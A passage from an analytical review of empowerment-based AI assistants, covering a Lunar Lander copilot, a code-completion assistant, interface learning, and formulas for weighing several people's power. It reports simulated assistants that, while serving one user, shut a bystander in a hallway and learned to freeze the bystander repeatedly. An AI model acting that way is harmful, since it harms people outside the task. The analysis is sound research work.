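The copilot then lands if the weight is below about 0.015 and hovers if it is above. The definition of empowerment does not determine whether the weight should be above or below that value, so a designer has to know that players want to land, and roughly how much landing is worth compared with staying in the air.

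Both copilots had the landing reward, so the study is a fair test of adding the empowerment bonus to it. The study does not test empowerment alone, which the hovering suggests would have failed. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of assistance through pure empowerment.

Du and colleagues compared the two copilots with each other, so it is also unclear how much either improved on having no copilot. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing without help landed at the goal 14% of the time, which suggests that Du and colleagues' copilot without the bonus was a weak baseline. A conventional copilot in the same study cut crashes from 86% to under 4% but also lowered the success rate, so preventing crashes is not enough to get people to the goal.

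A copilot can help people steady the craft without knowing their task or maximizing empowerment. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) tested such a copilot, and the human pilots using it succeeded about 90% of the time. The set-ups differ too much to rank this copilot against Du and colleagues'.

### The coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues used less information about the task. Their assistant learns to complete code up to the point where the code becomes hard to predict, and it gets no reward for code that works. They also left failed programs in the training data. The model that estimated how predictable the code was was given only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve.

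The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in the experiments it was trained on 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one solution attempted by a language model. The same model played the programmer in the simulated tests, so the assistant had trained on code by the "person" it was helping.

The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to 10 tokens of its own. Gemma-3-27B-it, acting as the programmer, solved 17.6% of 554 new problems with a small Llama assistant trained by Ellis and colleagues' method. It solved 7.0% with the same assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens of the same solutions, regardless of where they ended. Both assistants were trained on the same programmer's code, so this is good evidence that choosing where to stop matters.

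The size of the gain is less certain. In the abstract of the first version, Ellis and colleagues claim an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. In the detailed results, the gain over the 20-token baseline, averaged across the three assistants, is about 117% with one simulated programmer and 98% with another. Only one of the six pairings of assistant and programmer comes close to 192%. The abstract of the later conference version omits the figure.

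Simulated users can also mislead researchers about real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) had 283 people compare writing assistants. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. One trained with a simulator that had learned to behave like real users won 58.1%. The task and training method were different, but the result is a reason to give more weight to Ellis and colleagues' study with people.

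In that study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the extra training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
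| --- | --- | --- |
| would enjoy using more | 14 people | 4 people |
| more relevant suggestions | 11 people | 7 people |
| suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference has a p-value of 0.015, which corresponds to a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives 0.031). The difference in relevance was not significant. People accepted a higher share of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer, so they accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other assistant. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the empowerment assistant, but if accepted suggestions were of average length, they deleted a larger share of each one, 22% compared with 16%.

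Most participants preferred the more selective empowerment assistant, but its selection of predictable text may not be the reason, because it was also the only assistant with extra training on solutions to competitive programming problems. The 20-token baseline from the simulations would have been a better comparison.

People's preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Nothing suggests that the coding assistant disempowered its users, but their enjoyment of it does not show how much control they had.

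### Where the goals came in

The coding assistant got information about people's goals from its predictions, since what people are likely to write next depends on what they are trying to do. Its instructions included "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". In the study with people, the files also included starter code whose function names and comments described much of the task, such as reading a grid and a player's starting position.

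Ellis and colleagues also tuned how much total surprise a training completion could contain before it ended. In the simulations they set this limit to 0.32 bits, so each completion had a total probability of at least 80%. For the study with people they raised it to 4 bits because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. This lowered the minimum probability to about 6%. If each token is 97% predictable, the change raises the maximum length of a completion from 7 tokens to 91.

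A choice among four equally likely algorithms has 2 bits of surprise, so a training completion could include that choice, instead of leaving it to the programmer, and continue past it. The lay summary by Ellis and colleagues says the training text is what the assistant "is confident every human would write", which is a fair description of the lower threshold but not of the one people tested.

The researchers used people's preferences to choose this setting, just as Du and colleagues used landings to choose theirs. The participants' goals hardly varied either, because everyone working on a given problem had to pass the same test cases. The study therefore could not show whether the assistant helps people who start with similar code but want different programs.

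### An interface trained without a task reward

An earlier experiment came closer to testing information measures without a task reward. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained an interface that translates a person's commands into actions, such as moving a cursor. It starts with a random translation. The person tries to use it for 10 rounds, and the program estimates a score from what happened and picks another translation to try. The score is the mutual information between the command x and the change from state s to state s′:

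$$I(x;(s,s'))=\underbrace{I(s;x)}_{\text{state to command}}+\underbrace{I(x;s'\mid s)}_{\text{command to next state}}$$

The second term measures control over the next state. It has the same value for a normal keyboard and one with the keys scrambled, since each key still produces a different letter. Reddy and colleagues added the first term on the assumption that people's commands are less random when an interface is intuitive. That assumption is a model of human behavior, though it doesn't specify which goals people have.

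Twelve people used the method with a mouse whose movements had been altered. In under 30 minutes, the method found translations that let them reach their targets faster than a random translation did. The first author also used it to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success in 540,000 recorded examples from other interfaces.

The first term does not solve the scrambled keyboard problem. If the change of state reveals which key the person pressed, the two terms add up to the entropy of the keypresses, H(x). Scrambling the keyboard can therefore raise the score if it confuses someone into pressing keys at random, just as choosing doors at random raised effective empowerment. The method can still work when several commands have the same effect, because confusion then adds variation that does not affect the outcome.

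So a measure of influence can improve an interface without anyone rewarding it for success. But this program could only translate commands, not act on its own initiative as a copilot that hovers does, and a random translation is easy to beat.

### A test of empowerment by itself

No one appears to have independently replicated the studies by Du and colleagues or Ellis and colleagues by late 2026. Song and colleagues use empowerment to evaluate AI agents, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use mathematics and simulation, so neither study provides the missing test with people.

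In Lunar Lander, that test would compare a copilot rewarded only for the player's empowerment with unaided play and with a copilot rewarded only for landing. The researchers would no longer need a sweep to choose the weight c_emp, because scaling the reward's only term doesn't change which policy is best. They would still have to fix the horizon, the units and how readily the copilot overrides a command before seeing any results. They could train the copilot with random commands instead of a pilot that knows the landing site.

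For the coding assistant, participants could bring their own unfinished programs, and the researchers could fix the threshold in advance. The comparison assistant should learn from the same programs but stop after a fixed number of tokens. The researchers should give more weight to whether people finished what they set out to write than to how many suggestions they accepted.

In both cases the researchers would measure success only at the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often users attain their goal with how often they would by chance. They also warn that rewarding a system on such a measurement would corrupt the measurement.

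The players' goals would have to vary in kind, not just in where the flags are. Suppose some players want to land and others want to hover and photograph a crater. Without help, 14% of the first group and 50% of the second succeed. With a copilot that always hovers, none of the first group and 95% of the second succeed. All of these figures except the 14% are invented. The copilot then raises the average success rate if more than about 24% of players are photographers. Researchers could make the average rise or fall by choosing the mix of players, so they would need to report each group separately or find out what people who fly landers usually want to do.

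## Whose options count

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that designers must take care over whose empowerment an assistant maximizes, given how unequally people have held power in the past. Its method assumes a single human, who can also represent everyone except the robot. A designer could easily adapt the method to empower one chosen individual. Reversing the sign of the objective would make the assistant reduce a person's control, and somebody could use this to handicap political opponents.

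Treating everybody as one agent doesn't avoid the choice. If people act independently on separate parts of the world, the mutual information for the group is the sum of the individual amounts, so two people with 2 bits each score the same as one person with 4 bits and another with none.

### A box in the hallway

Yang and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025, revised in 2026), studied what happens to a second person when an assistant empowers only its user. The harm they call bystander disempowerment occurs when the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing or moves at random.

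Whether an assistant disempowers a bystander depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the bystander's total is 30 bits if the assistant does nothing, 20 if it acts at random, and 25 with the trained assistant. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to doing nothing but not relative to acting at random, so defining disempowerment requires a judgment about what the bystander was entitled to expect.

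Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for this harm. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with something else the assistant could have done. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the extra losses outweigh anything the bystander gains from the rest of its behaviour, the bystander ends up worse off. For example, if four extra blockages each reduce the bystander's empowerment by half a bit, the bystander loses 2 bits, and is worse off overall if the assistant's other effects add at most 1.5. The condition does little more than add up gains and losses. A designer can use it to decide what to look for, such as an assistant that closes a narrow passage, but not to predict how often an assistant will do it.

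Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a family of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. An assistant that maximizes empowerment isn't given either person's goal. It estimates a person's empowerment as the mutual information between their next action and their later position, assuming they are equally likely to take any action. In one grid, the assistant blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway by pushing a box. Moving aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

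The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of the generated environments, depending strongly on its objective and abilities. In one set of 110 layouts, an assistant that could push and pull boxes and maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal lay in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

Limiting the assistant's abilities did not reliably protect the bystander. In one example, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant with no body, which could move any box but could not get in anyone's way, also disempowered the bystander. When the researchers let it freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, it learned to do so increasingly often during training, although its objective did not mention the bystander.

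Changing the objective worked better. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward than before, and the bystander collected more. Neither person's reward depended on the other's, so the assistant was trading the user's success for the bystander's even though their goals did not conflict.

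These percentages depend on the layouts as well as the assistants. The harm requires a bottleneck, and the examples start with the user trapped in a corner, where moving boxes is the obvious way to help. The simulated people follow a fixed path-planning program, so they can look for another route but cannot complain or ask the assistant to stop. The simulations show that the harm requires neither ill will nor conflicting goals, but not how often it would happen in a real building, where a user might tell the robot to let the neighbour out, or might be pleased to have the hallway to themselves.

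### One person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham combine people in a way that gives extra weight to those with little power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here I_h is the individual power of person *h*, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot favours the least powerful. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power and adds 1/k^ξ to the sum, which the robot tries to keep small. With ξ = 1, raising the number of goals someone can attain from one to two lowers the sum by 0.5, while raising it from ten to eleven lowers the sum by only 0.009.

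Suppose four people have one bit each and ξ = 2. Each adds 2⁻² = ¼, so the sum is 1 and aggregate power is 0 bits. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person alone adds 1. The other three always add something more, however powerful they become, so the sum exceeds 1 and aggregate power is negative. No gain to the three can make up for the loss. In general, this protection holds against gains to *k* other people with one bit each as long as

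$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

The protection no longer holds when there is a fourth beneficiary. Five people with one bit each give a sum of 1.25. If one of them loses their bit and the other four go from two options to five, the sum falls to 1 + 4/25 = 1.16, so the robot makes the trade. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But with ξ = 2, the robot will violate such a right if four other people gain enough options.

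A designer can restore it by raising ξ. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that value, though, the robot would take two people from 2 bits to 1.1 in order to raise a third from 1 bit to 1.1. The axioms don't determine whether ξ should be 2 or 20. The 2025 simulation doesn't help choose either, because it included only one person, and ξ then just multiplies that person's power.

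Favouring the least powerful also requires comparing one person's bits with another's. If every arrangement of ten lamps counts as a goal, the robot will treat someone with four job offers and no lamps as less powerful than someone with ten lamps and one job offer.

### Three ways to move the box

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a box leaves a user with two places to go and a bystander with four. The robot can move the box in three ways.

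| What the robot does | User's places | Bystander's places | Total bits | Aggregate power, ξ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leaves the box alone | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| pushes it into the hallway | **16** | 1 | 4 | −0.09 |
| leaves it halfway across the hallway | 12 | 2 | **4.58** | 0.78 |
| takes it to a storeroom | 4 | 4 | 4 | **1** |

A robot that serves only its paying user pushes the box into the hallway and shuts the bystander in. A robot that gives both people's bits equal weight leaves the box halfway across. A robot that maximizes aggregate power with ξ = 1 takes the box to the storeroom, but with ξ below about 0.52 it would also leave the box halfway across.

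Even "equal weight" is ambiguous. A robot that added up places instead of bits would push the box into the hallway, for a total of 17 places. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of places, which already favours the person with fewer places.

Someone who buys a robotic wheelchair can reasonably expect it to work for them, just as a taxi passenger expects the driver to take them where they want to go rather than serve everyone on the street. But people also expect the driver not to run anyone over, and an objective that includes only the passenger's options gives the driver no reason to avoid this beyond the passenger's convenience.

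Heitzig and Potham describe a compromise in which the robot works for one user, perhaps by inferring the user's goals, but may not take actions that lower long-term aggregate power. In the example, this rules out pushing the box into the hallway. The robot may still leave the box halfway across. This halves the number of places the bystander can reach, but the user's gain more than makes up for that loss.

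Raising ξ would not change this. Whoever is worst off has two places both before and after the robot acts, while the other person has four before and twelve after. The formula satisfies an axiom called anonymity, which means that its result doesn't depend on who has which amount of power. It also doesn't account for the fact that the bystander never agreed to swap places with the user.

A designer could instead forbid the robot to leave anyone with less control than they would have had if it did nothing. This rule would allow only one of the three ways to move the box, which is taking it to the storeroom. Applied strictly, however, it would also stop a wheelchair from using a narrow hallway whenever somebody behind it had to wait. Someone must still decide how much inconvenience a bystander has to accept, however accurately the bystander's control is measured.

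### Who is on the list

The sum also requires a list of people to include. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics, and about who counts as human, to arise in very large settings, but they can also arise in a single household. Suppose two parents have 3 bits each and ξ = 1. Their aggregate power is 2 bits. If they have a baby with 1 bit and keep their own 3 bits each, the sum rises from ¼ to ¾ and aggregate power falls to 0.42 bits. Every additional person lowers aggregate power unless their own power is infinite, so a robot that updated its list after each birth would have a reason to discourage births.

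Removing people from the list raises aggregate power. If the baby died and the robot removed the baby from the list, aggregate power would return to 2 bits. The designer can prevent this by keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits each, so that a death counts as a loss. Leaving the baby off the list from the start would remove the robot's reason to prevent the birth, but the robot would then have no direct reason to protect the baby.

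### When the robot infers several people's goals

A robot that learns what people want faces the same choice as soon as it serves more than one of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended assistance games to several people with different rewards. Their robot maximizes a *social welfare function*, a rule for turning everyone's rewards into one number. They mention the sum of the rewards and the smallest reward as candidates, and use the sum. Suppose one plan gives two people rewards of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. A robot maximizing the sum would choose the first plan and one maximizing the smallest reward would choose the second, so even perfect knowledge of both people's goals would not settle which plan is right.

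So the need to choose a beneficiary is no reason to prefer value learning, because it counts against both approaches. The measure of power has one advantage here, because a person's capability for a goal always lies between 0 and 1, whereas rewards have no natural scale. Heitzig and Potham point out that nobody can therefore dominate the sum they use by having enormous rewards.

But knowing people's goals can remove some conflicts. If the bystander is reading and doesn't want to leave, pushing the box into the hallway doesn't hinder them for now. A robot that balances the two people's options would still take the box to the storeroom, even if this put the place the user wanted out of reach. A robot that infers the user's wishes may also find a reason to keep the hallway clear without any separate rule, but only if the user cares about the bystander.

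Another problem with inferring several people's goals is that people can gain by misleading the robot. Suppose two people share a room and the robot sets the temperature to the average of what they demonstrate. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so honest demonstrations give 22. If the second person demonstrates 28 instead, they get exactly 24. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations is vulnerable to such exaggeration, and that a person's best misleading demonstration is easy to compute. They compare such exaggeration with the behaviour of the users who taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016.

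A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that better design cannot remove the problem entirely. If people may want anything, the only methods that never reward strategic behaviour restrict the robot to two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues reduce the problem by making people experience the results of their own demonstrations. Someone who sets a room to 28 degrees only to influence the robot will prefer to be honest if they have to sit in it for long enough. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when each voter's own choice affects them directly, with the same weight as the group's decision.

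An assistant that relies on channel capacity doesn't learn from what people do, so they can't influence it by exaggerating their wishes. But if an assistant favours the least powerful and estimates people's skill from their behaviour, they can gain its help by pretending to be less capable. Suppose two people can each choose between two rooms, and one deliberately picks the wrong room half the time to seem less skilled. With ζ = 2 and only the rooms as goals, that person's measured power falls from 1 bit to −1 bit. If ξ = 1 and the assistant has a device that would add one bit to either person's power, it gives the device to the person who is pretending.
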